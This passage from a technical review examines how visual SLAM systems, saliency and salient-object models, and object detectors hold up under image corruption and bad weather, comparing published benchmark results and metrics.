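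In both learned systems, corruption can cause errors in the proposed matches, the confidences or both. Suppose the camera's motion shifts the scene by 10 pixels, but 60 of 100 matches fall on frost that stays still on the lens. A least-squares estimate of the shift is a weighted average of the matches, which is 4 pixels if the weights are equal. If the network assigns a confidence of 0.9 to the scene matches and 0.1 to the frost matches, the estimate improves to 8.6 pixels. If it assigns higher confidence to the frost than to the scene, the estimate falls below 4 pixels. A classical system that discards the minority as outliers would keep the frost matches and estimate no camera motion.

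The systems also differ in when they stop tracking. *Why does Deep Learning Improve Visual SLAM?* (Cioffi and Scaramuzza, 2026) describes the rule in ORB-SLAM3, the successor to ORB-SLAM2. If too few matches fit the estimated pose (fewer than seven in the paper's tests), the system compares the frame with a keyframe instead. If that also fails, it marks tracking as lost and searches its whole map. DPVO and DROID-SLAM have no such rule. In two drone recordings with a 0.1-second gap, every version of ORB-SLAM3 lost track, while the learned systems continued by extrapolating the drone's motion at constant velocity.

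### How small errors build up

If a car drives straight for 100 metres and its estimated heading is off by a steady 1 degree, its estimated position will be about 1.7 metres (100 × sin 1°) too far to one side. After a kilometre, the error will be about 17 metres.

The error grows faster if the heading drifts. When the heading error increases by $\kappa$ radians per metre, the sideways error after $s$ metres is roughly $\kappa s^2/2$, so ten times the distance produces a hundred times the error. At 0.01 degrees per metre, the heading is 1 degree off after 100 metres and the position 0.9 metres off. After a kilometre, the heading is 10 degrees off and the position about 87 metres off.

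The absolute pose error (APE) is computed after rotating and rescaling the estimated path to fit the true one. This removes any heading or scale error that is constant from the start, so the APE measures only errors that change along the way. A single camera is especially prone to these because its estimate of scale can also drift. According to Mur-Artal and Tardós, a stereo or depth camera solves that problem.

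### One route, 115 corrupted versions

Thomas and colleagues tested ORB-SLAM2, DPVO and DROID-SLAM with a single camera on KITTI sequence 00, an urban drive. They made 115 corrupted versions of the sequence by applying 23 types of corruption at five severities each. "Image-space" corruptions ignore the layout of the scene, and "compound" corruptions combine two effects.

| Group | Corruptions | Versions | Usable ORB-SLAM2 paths |
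|---|---|---|---|
| Image-space | The ImageNet-C set without fog and frosted glass | 65 | 37 of 63 attempts (59%) |
| Geometry-aware | Near focus, far focus, flash, fog, sensor noise, low light, rain | 35 | 15 of 23 attempts (65%) |
| Compound | Contrast with brightness, fog or rain | 15 | 10 of 15 attempts (67%) |

A path counted as usable if it was not empty and its timestamps could be matched to those of the true path, even if it was short or inaccurate. ORB-SLAM2 returned no usable path under Gaussian noise, impulse noise or snow at any recorded severity, but it performed much better under brightness changes and JPEG compression.

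DPVO and DROID-SLAM returned a usable path in every recorded attempt, but their APE often exceeded 100 metres under geometry-aware and compound corruptions. Thomas and colleagues consider this kind of failure harder to handle in practice. A robot that detects it is lost can switch to another sensor, while a smooth but wrong path may reach its planning software without warning. The networks' confidences rate individual matches, and nobody has calibrated them against the error of the whole path, so they cannot be used to detect such failures as they stand.

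The systems also drifted on clean video, so corruption may not have caused all of the drift. On the 11 clean KITTI routes, where all three systems returned a path, the median APE was 64.9 metres for DPVO and 82.0 for DROID-SLAM. ORB-SLAM2 had a median of 8.2 metres but was 518 metres off on one route. Some of the corrupted videos also used only a subset of the frames, so subtracting the clean error would not reliably measure the effect of corruption.

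### Why average error needs the valid-run rate

The valid-run rate is the share of attempts that produce a usable path. Without it, average error can make a system that fails on hard videos look better than one that finishes them. Suppose system A returns a path for six of ten videos, with an error of 5 metres on each, and loses track on the other four. System B returns a path for all ten, with an error of 8 metres on the same six and 120 metres on the other four. The average error over returned paths is 5 metres for A and 52.8 metres for B, so A looks about ten times as accurate, although its error is only 3 metres lower on the videos that both finished.

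One alternative is to give every failed run a fixed error of $p$ metres. A's average is then $3 + 0.4p$, which is lower than B's only if $p$ is below 124.5 metres, so the choice of penalty determines which system ranks higher. Thomas and colleagues instead report the valid-run rate first and then the error over valid runs only. ORB-SLAM2's errors still aren't comparable with those of the learned trackers, because the errors come from different sets of videos. A fair comparison would use errors from the runs that all the systems completed, together with each system's valid-run rate.

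### DPVO against DROID-SLAM

DPVO and DROID-SLAM can be compared directly because neither lost track. Among the settings with results for both systems, DPVO had the lower APE in 30 of 43 image-space settings, while DROID-SLAM had the lower APE in all 33 geometry-aware settings and 14 of 15 compound ones. A team that tested only image-space corruptions would therefore choose a different system from one that tested only geometry-aware corruptions.

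Thomas and colleagues argue that geometry-aware corruptions change which parts of a scene remain useful for matching. In their account, DROID-SLAM has more matches to fall back on and can correct its whole path, while small, consistent errors accumulate in DPVO. This is plausible, but depth cannot be the whole explanation. DROID-SLAM also did better under sensor noise, which does not depend on distance. And although DPVO did better at every tested severity when brightness and contrast corruptions were applied separately, DROID-SLAM did better at all five severities when they were combined, by an average of 5.5 metres.

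The counts are also weaker evidence than they seem. The five severities of a corruption are closely related, so the 33 geometry-aware settings amount to seven corruptions on one route, with one run each. Of the 65 image-space settings, 22 lack a result for at least one of the two systems. If DROID-SLAM had done better in all 22, DPVO would have led in only 30 of 65. The route itself may favour DROID-SLAM, because it crosses its own path several times and only DROID-SLAM can use those crossings to correct its drift. On recorded drives from another dataset, 4Seasons, the system that did better in rain and winter weather also did better in the matching compound tests, but this was not true for evening light.

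Error did not always increase with severity. Under geometry-aware rain, DROID-SLAM's APE fell from 111.9 metres at severity 1 to 87.9 at severity 5, while DPVO's stayed between 125.5 and 129.2. Thomas and colleagues suggest that heavier rain changes which image details remain usable and so alters the path the optimisation takes. The drop could also be due to chance, because a second run at the same severity might have given a different error. Under either explanation, the result is not evidence that heavy rain helps.

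### Which part of a learned tracker helps

Unlike Thomas and colleagues, Cioffi and Scaramuzza tested the parts of each system separately. They kept ORB-SLAM3's overall design and replaced its feature matching with DROID-SLAM's optical flow network. In a second version, they also used the network's confidences to weight the matches. They ran each system three times on 15 simulated sequences from TartanAir and 10 recordings from a racing drone. Both sets contain fast motion, and some sequences are also dark or show surfaces with little texture.

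| System | TartanAir sequences tracked | Drone sequences tracked | Mean drone error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM3 | 8 of 15 | 4 of 10 | – |
| With learned matching | 15 of 15 | 5 of 10 | – |
| With learned matching and confidence | 15 of 15 | 10 of 10 | 0.63 |
| DPVO | 15 of 15 | 10 of 10 | 1.38 |
| DROID-SLAM | 15 of 15 | 10 of 10 | 2.87 |

Two of the drone sequences contain the gap described earlier, and the scores for these cover only the part before it.

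Learned matching alone kept ORB-SLAM3 on track in simulation, where the network had been trained. On the real drone footage, ORB-SLAM3 also needed the confidences, probably because the network's matches were less reliable there. With both, the modified ORB-SLAM3 had a lower average error than the fully learned systems and could still report when it had lost tracking, so better matching does not require continuous output.

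These results concern fast flight more than image corruption. ORB-SLAM3 searches for each point near where it would appear at constant camera velocity, so a sudden turn can make it miss even sharp points. Running the modified system on the corrupted KITTI drive would test whether learned matching also works under noise and snow.

### Dirt and water on the lens

In *QueensCAMP*, Bruno, Colombini and Givigi (2024) studied camera faults indoors. They carried a drone with a depth camera around a room by hand, recording 16 sequences while a motion-capture system measured the true path. They then made six copies of each sequence, each with a different artificial fault, for a total of 112 sequences and almost 200,000 images.

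The study compared the depth-camera version of ORB-SLAM2 with TartanVO, a learned odometry system. It reported an error for ORB-SLAM2 only if the system tracked at least half of the images. The table averages the published errors for each fault.

| Fault | Sequences tracked by ORB-SLAM2 | ORB-SLAM2 error (m) | TartanVO error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 of 16 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Underexposure | 11 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
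| Overexposure | 13 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Dirt | 3 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| Broken lens | 10 | 1.54 | 1.25 |
| Condensation | 8 | 1.78 | 1.55 |
| Wet lens | 16 | 1.86 | 1.64 |

ORB-SLAM2 failed on 13 of the 16 sequences with dirt on the lens, although its error on the rest was lower than with any of the other three lens faults. Underexposure caused it to lose three more sequences than it did without the fault, and its average error fell slightly because those sequences no longer counted towards it. On the 11 sequences that it still tracked, the average error was 0.37 metres with or without underexposure.

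A high valid-run rate can be misleading too. ORB-SLAM2 tracked all 16 sequences with a wet lens, including two that it had lost on the original images because the camera faced blank surfaces for a long time. Bruno and colleagues explain that it was mostly tracking the marks on the lens. With a broken lens, it estimated almost no camera motion in one sequence, as expected when most matches come from a pattern that stays still.

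The wet-lens errors are also very large for the space. The capture area measured 5 by 7.5 metres. If the camera had covered the floor evenly, a system that always placed it in the centre would be off by about 2.4 metres on average, which is not much worse than the wet-lens error of 1.86 metres.

TartanVO always returned a path and was almost unaffected by exposure, but the four lens faults raised its error by about 70% to 130%. As in the KITTI study, the feature-based system often stopped where the learned one continued with a larger error. This difference does not always hold, because a feature-based tracker also drifts if the corruption supplies enough false features, as the wet lens did.

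### Depth cameras, shaking and delays

A robot can also have a noisy depth sensor, a shaking camera or data that arrives late. *From Perfect to Noisy World Simulation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates such faults in eight scanned rooms and offices. Its benchmark has 124 fault settings and 1,000 sequences, and each result averages three runs in each of the eight scenes.

Weather effects harmed the colour images most, followed by noise, then compression and other processing. With a single colour camera, the error of GO-SLAM, a learned system, rose from 0.4 centimetres on clean images to 72 centimetres under frost. Depth measurements can reduce the error. Under Gaussian noise, GO-SLAM's error was 7.8 centimetres with the colour camera alone and 1.7 centimetres with a depth camera.

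ORB-SLAM3 lost track completely under some image corruptions and often when depth values were missing. Both ORB-SLAM3 and GO-SLAM did comparatively well when Xu and colleagues shook the camera or simulated faster motion. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the systems' ability to adjust the whole path and correct loops. SplaTAM-S, which builds its map from small coloured blobs, withstood most image corruptions but failed in most tests with a shaking camera.

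In a smaller experiment, Xu and colleagues added faults one after another, so each row of this table includes the faults above it. Errors are in centimetres.

| Fault added | GO-SLAM | SplaTAM-S |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Snow | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Motion blur | 13.9 | 0.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 19.6 | 0.8 |
| JPEG compression | 12.7 | 0.8 |
| Noise in the depth images | 21.1 | 13.2 |
| Delay between colour and depth | 32.7 | 30.7 |

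Four corruptions of the colour images barely affected SplaTAM-S, but noise in the depth images raised its error more than fifteenfold. It probably relied mainly on depth, so a test that corrupted only the colour images would have missed its main weakness. The last fault, a delay between two sensors, affects timing rather than image quality. Timing also caused trouble for NASA's Mars helicopter.

Xu and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy on clean sequences and accuracy under these faults, whereas in object detection clean AP was a fair guide to AP under corruption. But they tested only six systems, and they counted any run without a final path as an error of 1 metre, which affects the averages. Some learned systems failed to produce a path because the computer ran out of graphics memory. That is a limitation for a robot, but it is different from failing to interpret a corrupted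 image.

### Searching for the point of failure

*SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) replaced severity levels with physical units where possible, such as millimetres of rain per hour and metres of visibility in fog. The same visibility distance can still describe different fog densities, depending on how visibility is defined. An object at that distance contributes 2% of its original light to the image in *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, compared with 5% in RobustSpring, so "50 metres" means denser fog in *SLAM Adversarial Lab*.

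Their software can search for the severity at which a system fails. The user sets a limit, such as an absolute error of 1.5 metres, and a range in which one end passes and the other fails. The program tests the midpoint, keeps the half that still contains the change from pass to fail, and repeats. With a range of width $W$ and a tolerance of $\tau$, this takes

$$2 + \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{W}{\tau} \right\rceil$$

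trials, including the two ends. For visibility from 10 to 200 metres and a tolerance of 5 metres, it takes eight.

Hefny and colleagues ran this search for ORB-SLAM3 on a short stereo driving sequence from KITTI, altered to look like a foggy night. The error rose from 0.3 metres at a visibility of 24 metres to 28.3 metres at a visibility of 21. Testing only at 20 and 50 metres would have revealed the failure but not how suddenly it began. In a second search, Photo-SLAM kept track of an indoor drone when 45% of frames were missing at random and lost it at 47%.

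Before these searches, they tested seven systems at fixed corruption levels. ORB-SLAM3 completed the KITTI drive even in rain of 200 millimetres per hour, with an error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.13 on the clean video. The test used a stereo camera and only 200 frames, which may partly explain why the result looks far better than ORB-SLAM2's on the other KITTI route. In a separate test of feature tracking, ORB features failed completely in the same rain, so the failure of one component in isolation does not reliably predict whether the full system will fail.

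DROID-SLAM was again steady. Its error on an indoor sequence was 11.4 centimetres on the clean images and 10.9 with a badly cracked lens, while ORB-SLAM3's rose from 1.0 to 17.1 centimetres. ORB-SLAM3 had a depth camera and DROID-SLAM did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learned matching. Percentage increases can also exaggerate the damage. ORB-SLAM3's error grew about seventeenfold only because it was so small on the clean images, and with the cracked lens it was about 1.6 times DROID-SLAM's.

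Compression did fairly little harm to SLAM in these studies. ORB-SLAM2 performed much better under JPEG compression than under noise on KITTI, and limiting an indoor video to 0.3 megabits per second raised ORB-SLAM3's error by only 7%. With a single camera, GO-SLAM's error under JPEG was about 1 centimetre when the compression was constant and 3 centimetres when it varied from frame to frame, far below the 72 centimetres under frost. JPEG did much more damage to optical flow and to YOLO-World's detections. Optical flow may suffer more because a flow model has to be accurate at every pixel, while a camera's pose can be computed from a modest number of good matches.

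The search for a failure point works best if a system that fails at one severity also fails at every higher one. But error does not always rise with severity. DROID-SLAM's error fell in heavier simulated rain, GO-SLAM's fell when Xu and colleagues added JPEG compression to three other faults, and ORB-SLAM2's fell in some of the overexposed QueensCAMP sequences. If a system fails in light rain, recovers in moderate rain and fails again in a downpour, the search could find one boundary and miss the others. A few extra trials at severities presumed safe would help detect this.

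## Saliency models on degraded images

Corrupting an image can change the correct answer in saliency research, unlike in object detection, where noise can make a detector miss a bus but doesn't change the bus's location.

"Saliency" refers to two different tasks. Gaze prediction produces a map of where people are likely to look. Salient object detection produces a mask of the most prominent object, much as a segmentation model does, but without classifying it.

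Researchers have tested both tasks under corruption far less than they have tested detection or segmentation. Detection benchmarks cover thousands of images and dozens of models, while the main gaze study started from 100 images, used four kinds of corruption at two strengths each, and tested models from 2019 or earlier.

### Scores for gaze and for masks

An eye tracker records fixations, the points where a viewer's eyes briefly rest. Blurring the fixations of several viewers gives a gaze map. The simplest score is the correlation coefficient (CC) between this map and the model's predicted map, which is 1 for a perfect match. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the predicted map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the fixations.

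Both scores reward a model for predicting the middle of the picture, where viewers tend to look anyway, partly because photographers put their subjects there. *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* (Gide, Dodge and Karam, 2016) shows a plain central blob scoring higher on CC than a real saliency model. Shuffled AUC corrects for this by measuring the probability that the model gives a higher value to a real fixation than to a point where people looked in some other picture. The central blob scores about 0.5 on this metric, which is chance.

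For masks, the mean absolute error compares the predicted value $S_i$ with the true value $G_i$ (0 or 1) at each of $N$ pixels, and the F-measure combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$MAE = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|S_i-G_i|, \qquad F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P+R}$$

Researchers usually set $\beta^2$ to 0.3 in the F-measure, which gives precision more weight than recall. The mean absolute error penalizes missing a small object only slightly. If the object covers 4% of the picture, an empty mask has an error of only 0.04, even though its recall is zero.

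### When people look elsewhere

Suppose 70% of viewers' gaze on a clean photograph falls on a station sign and 30% on an advertisement. Blur makes the sign unreadable, and the shares become 30% on the sign and 70% on the advertisement. Model A predicts 70/30 for both versions, while model B changes its prediction to 30/70 for the blurred one. The table gives each model's overlap score on the blurred photograph, calculated by taking the smaller of the predicted and actual shares for each place and adding them.

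| | Overlap with its own clean prediction | Overlap with gaze on the clean picture | Overlap with gaze on the blurred picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Model A scores better on the first two measures, but only model B correctly predicts where people look in the blurred image. Optical flow models can also make stable but wrong predictions, though noise and compression don't change the true motion. Degrading an image may change where people look, so gaze data recorded on the original may no longer be the correct reference for a saliency model.

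Let $s$ be a score that is higher for better predictions, $I$ and $I_c$ the clean and corrupted pictures, and $G$ and $G_c$ the gaze recorded on each. The loss of a model $f$ then has two parts:

$$s(f(I),G)-s(f(I_c),G_c) = \left[s(f(I),G)-s(f(I_c),G)\right] + \left[s(f(I_c),G)-s(f(I_c),G_c)\right]$$

The first bracketed term is the loss measured against fixations recorded on the clean images. The second is the effect of replacing those fixations with ones recorded on the corrupted images. Measuring the second term requires eye tracking on the corrupted images, which is expensive and probably one reason such studies are rare.

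### Gaze on 19 versions of a picture

In *How is Gaze Influenced by Image Transformations?*, Che, Borji and colleagues (2019) recorded people's gaze on altered versions of 100 pictures from CAT2000, an eye-tracking dataset that includes photographs, cartoons, art and fractals. They made 18 versions of each picture. Eight are corruptions: motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and reduced contrast, at two strengths each. In the other ten, the picture is rotated, sheared, flipped, cropped or reduced to a line drawing.

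Forty people looked at each image they were shown for four seconds, with no task. Each person saw only four or five of the 19 versions of a picture, so that memory of it would influence their gaze less. Ten people saw each version. Because different groups often saw different versions, part of any difference between two gaze maps comes from differences between people.

Noise and JPEG compression changed gaze relatively little, motion blur changed it more, and strong rotation, shearing and cropping changed it most. Very low contrast drew gaze towards the centre. In a railway scene, viewers still looked at the station sign through heavy noise, but when Che and colleagues cropped the sign out, attention moved to advertisements and a train.

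An earlier version of the study, *Invariance Analysis of Saliency Models versus Human Gaze During Scene Free Viewing* (Che, Borji and colleagues, 2018), reports how well viewers' gaze predicted that of other viewers on each version of the images. This agreement is a ceiling for models, since other people's gaze is usually the best predictor of where a person will look.

| Version | Shuffled AUC | NSS |
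|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.73 | 3.44 |
| Reduced contrast, mild | 0.72 | 3.01 |
| Reduced contrast, strong | 0.70 | 3.43 |
| Gaussian noise, mild | 0.71 | 3.03 |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 0.70 | 3.03 |
| JPEG, quality 5 | 0.70 | 2.92 |
| JPEG, quality 0 | 0.70 | 2.86 |
| Motion blur, 15 pixels | 0.66 | 2.57 |
| Motion blur, 35 pixels | 0.65 | 2.59 |
| Rotation by 135 degrees | 0.65 | 2.10 |

A model as good as a human viewer would fall from 0.73 to 0.65 under the stronger motion blur. Comparing that score only with the model's score on clean images would make the model look fragile, even though the drop came from the viewers becoming harder to predict.

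Strongly reducing contrast changed where viewers looked, but they still agreed with one another as well as they did on clean images, as measured by NSS. This was partly because more of them looked at the middle of the image. Shuffled AUC, which discounts that bias toward the middle, fell slightly.

### Model failures and moving answers

Che and colleagues tested 22 models, 15 built on hand-designed features such as colour contrast and seven neural networks. The neural networks scored higher on average, but some of them failed badly under strong noise or very low contrast. ML-Net marked a false region in the upper left of noisy pictures, and SALICON marked the whole picture as salient when contrast was very low.

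Three of the older models, AWS, ContextAware and Torralba, had the steadiest scores across the different versions of the images. Many older methods blur or shrink an image before looking for contrast, which removes some noise and may partly explain this. The choice of model affected the score more than the choice of alteration did.

Strong noise gives the clearest evidence of real failure, because people mostly kept looking at the same places while several networks' predictions shifted. Strong rotation and shearing also lowered the models' scores, but they changed human gaze too. Most models scored higher when Che and colleagues compared their predictions for altered pictures with human gaze on the clean ones. The second bracket in the equation above was therefore usually positive, and the change in human gaze accounted for part of the drop in score.

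Two groups of alterations give a rough idea of how much of the networks' loss in score could come from viewers agreeing less about where to look. The "valid" group, which hardly changed gaze, contains the clean pictures, mild noise, JPEG at quality 5, mildly reduced contrast, slight shearing and two kinds of flip. The "invalid" group contains the stronger motion blur and various rotations, shears and crops. Four networks averaged a shuffled AUC of 0.65 on the first group and 0.60 on the second. Viewer agreement, which sets the ceiling for these scores, fell from 0.71 to 0.68. The networks thus lost about 0.05 on average, while the ceiling fell by about 0.04. Two of the networks score almost identically on the second group, which may be a copying error. Without them, the average loss is about 0.06, still not much more than the drop in agreement.

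The two groups also had different effects when used as training data. The table compares further training on clean CAT2000 pictures with further training on each group. The scores are CC on held-out pictures from the group named in the heading.

| Network | Valid group: trained on clean | Valid group: trained on valid | Invalid group: trained on clean | Invalid group: trained on invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
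| SAM-VGG | 0.761 | 0.775 | 0.755 | 0.727 |
| SAM-ResNet | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.758 | 0.751 |
| ML-Net | 0.597 | 0.598 | 0.573 | 0.555 |
| SALICON | 0.530 | 0.548 | 0.538 | 0.534 |

Training on the valid group raised the scores of all four networks, but by less than 0.02. Training on clean pictures alone had already raised SAM-VGG's score from 0.48 to 0.76, so most of its improvement came from learning about this kind of picture and these viewers. Training on the invalid group lowered every score. Che and colleagues attribute this to labels that no longer match where people look. That would explain the drop only if the altered pictures kept the gaze labels of the clean ones, because labels from gaze recorded on the altered pictures would be correct.

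Ordinary data augmentation can make saliency labels wrong even when it leaves classification labels correct. For example, a rotated photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but viewers may no longer look at the dog first.

Even after training on all the altered versions, the best network, Che and colleagues' own GazeGAN, reached a CC of only 0.76, while viewers predicted one another with an average CC of about 0.92.

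### Higher scores on worse pictures

In an earlier study, Gide and colleagues tested 20 saliency models on 54 pictures with blur, noise or JPEG compression at three levels. Most models scored higher at the medium and high levels than at the low level, where the pictures were almost clean.

The 14 viewers in that dataset were rating image quality, and Gide and colleagues think they very likely looked at the damage itself, which the models also marked as salient. The corruption would then have moved the viewers' fixations closer to the models' predictions, so the higher scores are not evidence that the models are robust to it.

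Blur may also make gaze easier to predict by removing competing details. Gide and colleagues ran the models on a second dataset, in which 64 people viewed 168 natural images at different resolutions. On two of the five scores, most models again did better with more blur. Shuffled AUC rose only for images of medium or high complexity, and the other two scores showed no trend.

The viewers' task may explain why studies disagree about noise. *How does image noise affect actual and predicted human gaze allocation* (Röhrbein, Goddard and colleagues, 2015) found that noise changed gaze and drew it towards the centre, and that the amount of noise mattered more than its type. Saliency models did not show the same sensitivity. The viewers were assessing image quality, as in Gide and colleagues' first dataset, whereas Che and colleagues' viewers, who tolerated noise well, had no task. A driver looking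 for pedestrians has a different task again, so these gaze recordings may not be the right reference for a driving system.

### Masks in bad weather

A salient object keeps its outline in fog, so its ground-truth mask is more likely to stay valid than a gaze map. But people may find a different object most prominent in the degraded image. *WXSOD* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) handles this differently in its two test sets. The first has 1,500 images, most with simulated rain, snow, fog, darkness, overexposure or a pair of these, and keeps the masks drawn for the clean originals. The second has 554 real photographs from web searches. Seven people marked the salient objects directly on these, and Chen and colleagues kept the objects that at least half of the group chose.

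They trained the same network on different collections of pictures. DUTS is an existing dataset of mostly clean photographs.

| Training pictures | Error, simulated weather | F-measure, simulated weather | Error, real weather | F-measure, real weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUTS | 0.061 | 0.773 | 0.020 | 0.869 |
| WXSOD scenes, clean | 0.047 | 0.776 | 0.021 | 0.870 |
| WXSOD scenes, with simulated weather | 0.023 | 0.871 | 0.016 | 0.883 |

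Training on simulated weather raised the F-measure by 0.095 on simulated weather but by only 0.013 on real photographs. The network trained on clean images already did well on the real photographs, which left less room for improvement. The real weather may have been milder, since Chen and colleagues selected photographs partly for image quality. The network trained on simulated weather may also have learned features specific to the simulation software, which generated the weather in both the training images and the simulated test images.

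The lower errors on real photographs may also partly reflect smaller objects. Objects covering at most 5% of the picture appear in 40% of the real photographs and 28% of the simulated ones, and even an empty mask has an error of 0.05 or less on pictures with such small objects.

Despite these differences, the 18 models in the benchmark ranked in much the same order on both test sets, with a rank correlation of about 0.92 between their errors on the two sets. A developer could therefore use simulated weather to choose between models with some confidence, but not to predict how much weather training would help on real photographs.

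The backbone made a large difference. Chen and colleagues' network had an error of 0.036 on simulated weather with ResNet-50 in its main branch, compared with 0.022 with the transformer Swin-B. This resembles the results for detectors, but without clean scores, we can't tell whether Swin-B resists weather better or is simply better at finding objects. We also can't tell from these tests whether two conclusions from detection hold here, that clean performance predicts performance under corruption and that a better head helps less than a better backbone. Corruption tests of salient-object models appear to be scarce, and both conclusions remain largely unchecked for them.

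*COD10K-C* (2026) tests models on a task closely related to saliency detection, outlining camouflaged objects, using images corrupted at five severities. The models kept about 97% of their clean Dice score in fog. Rain lowered the score of one model, SINet-v2, from 0.734 to 0.632, Gaussian noise lowered it to 0.566, and motion blur did even more harm. Fog was also among the mildest corruptions for YOLO-World, while noise and motion blur were much more harmful. Camouflaged objects may be especially vulnerable to noise and blur because often only faint differences in texture distinguish them from the background.

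RobustCODLite, the model that *COD10K-C* proposes, fell from 0.685 on clean images to 0.566 under noise. It kept 83% of its clean score, compared with 77% for SINet-v2, but the two models had the same score on the noisy images. Under rain, RobustCODLite scored higher than SINet-v2, at 0.664.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Guided Co-salient Object Detection*, tested models that find the object shared by a group of pictures. They used frost, motion blur, defocus blur, Gaussian noise and an adversarial attack to corrupt half of each group. They report that their method, which learns a description of the shared object from the group, did better than existing ones. Models can use the clean pictures to work out what to look for, so this test is easier than one in which every picture is corrupted.

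## Simulated and recorded bad weather as a check on artificial corruptions

An artificial corruption changes only the image. The street, traffic and camera stay the same, so if a detector finds fewer cars, the corruption must be the cause. But the test can't show whether real rain would have the same effect. Recordings capture real weather, but many other things change along with it. Thomas and colleagues point out that in 4Seasons, a collection of drives filmed in different seasons, weather and light vary together with the route, traffic, camera response and motion. A lower score on a rainy drive could come from the rain, from cars being further away, or from a darker sky.

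Simulated weather lies between other artificial corruptions and recorded bad weather. Like the former, it starts from a clean image, but it calculates the effect of fog or rain from the layout of the scene.

### Fog and other effects that depend on distance

Fog is relatively easy to simulate because a short formula, which RobustSpring uses, describes most of its effect. In uniform fog, every metre of air removes the same fraction of the light passing through it, so the fraction of an object's light that remains after a distance $d$ is $e^{-\beta d}$, where $\beta$ is the density of the fog. The brightness of the fog makes up the rest of the pixel's value.

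If $\beta$ is 0.02 per metre and a car is 50 metres away, the exponent is −1, so about 37% of the car's light reaches the camera. The table shows this percentage at other distances for the three fog densities in Foggy Cityscapes, a version of Cityscapes with simulated fog. The visibility column gives the distance at which 5% of the light reaches the camera.

| $\beta$ (per metre) | Visibility | 25 m | 50 m | 100 m | 200 m |
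|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 88% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 78% | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 61% | 37% | 14% | 2% |

Contrast falls by the same share. The fog adds the same light to a pedestrian's coat and a wall right behind it, so the added light does not affect the difference between them. If the coat is 40 grey levels darker than the wall in clear air, the difference in the densest fog is about 15 levels at 50 metres and 5 at 100. The ImageNet-C fog ignores distance, so a bus ten metres away can lose as much contrast as one at the end of the street.

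The formula leaves out some features of real fog, which can be patchy and can glow around headlights. A real camera also adds noise after the fog has reduced the contrast, while the formula weakens the noise already in the clean photograph along with the rest of the image. Simulated fog can therefore look cleaner than real fog.

3D Common Corruptions, which Kar, Yeo and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the same idea to other effects. The software needs a depth map, which gives the distance to the surface at every pixel. It computes fog directly from this distance. For focus, it keeps surfaces at one chosen distance sharp and blurs others more the farther they are in front of or behind that distance. "Near focus" keeps the foreground sharp and blurs the background, and "far focus" does the opposite.

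Motion blur also depends on distance. If a camera moves sideways by $t$ metres while the shutter is open, a point at distance $d$ smears over roughly $ft/d$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With $f = 1{,}000$ and a movement of 10 centimetres, a parked car 5 metres away smears over 20 pixels, and one 50 metres away smears over 2. The ordinary ImageNet-C motion blur would smear both equally.

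These effects are only as accurate as the depth map. If an estimator places a car at 40 metres when it is at 50, the densest fog lets through 45% of the car's light instead of 37%. Depth errors at object edges can be worse, because part of the object then gets the same fog as the background.

### Faster R-CNN in simulated fog and on recorded drives

Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear Cityscapes images and tested it on Foggy Cityscapes. Its AP fell from 36.4 on clear images to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 as the fog became denser. The detector kept about half of its clean AP in the densest fog, but its AP averaged only 12.2 over the 15 artificial corruptions.

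The study treats Foggy Cityscapes as a test of natural conditions, although the fog is simulated and both the traffic and the labels come from clear days. The labels probably make the fog look more harmful than it is. In the densest fog, only 2% of the light from a car 200 metres away reaches the camera, so nobody could see the car, but a model that fails to detect it is still marked wrong. People who label photographs of real fog would leave such a car out, because they can only mark what they can identify.

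Michaelis and colleagues tested recorded conditions with BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos labeled by weather and time of day. They trained one Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images and another on daytime images. Each weather test set had the same number of images, 725, because AP tends to fall as a test set grows.

| Training images | Test images | AP | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
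| Clear weather | Clear | 27.8 | – |
| Clear weather | Rainy | 27.6 | 99% |
| Clear weather | Snowy | 23.6 | 85% |
| Daytime | Day | 30.0 | – |
| Daytime | Night | 21.5 | 72% |

Rain appears to do almost no harm, but Michaelis and colleagues warn that many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads, so the result provides little evidence about heavy rain or drops on the windscreen. Recorded data have no severity setting, and a label such as "rainy" can cover anything from a damp street to a downpour. The validation set contained only 13 foggy images, too few to check Foggy Cityscapes against real fog.

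Michaelis and colleagues conclude that performance on artificial corruptions predicts performance in natural conditions. Their main evidence is that one change to the training data improved both. This is encouraging, but it comes from differently trained versions of a single detector, so it doesn't show that different detectors would rank in the same order on artificial corruptions as in natural conditions.

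### Newer detectors in recorded weather

Two studies from 2026 tested newer detectors on recorded bad weather without first adapting them to it. Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, drove a car with five cameras along campus, highway, residential and rural routes. They labelled 750 frames by hand, 30 for each of 25 combinations of route and conditions. They compared the large version of YOLOv8, a fast one-stage detector, with Co-DETR and with SAM 3, which received the class names as text. The table gives the detectors' AP, averaged over the four routes.

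| Condition | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | 35.1 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
| Low light | 39.6 | 54.6 | 59.7 |
| No light | 25.5 | 30.9 | 45.0 |
| Fog | 33.2 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| Rain | 36.9 | 59.5 | 58.4 |
| Snow | 34.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 |

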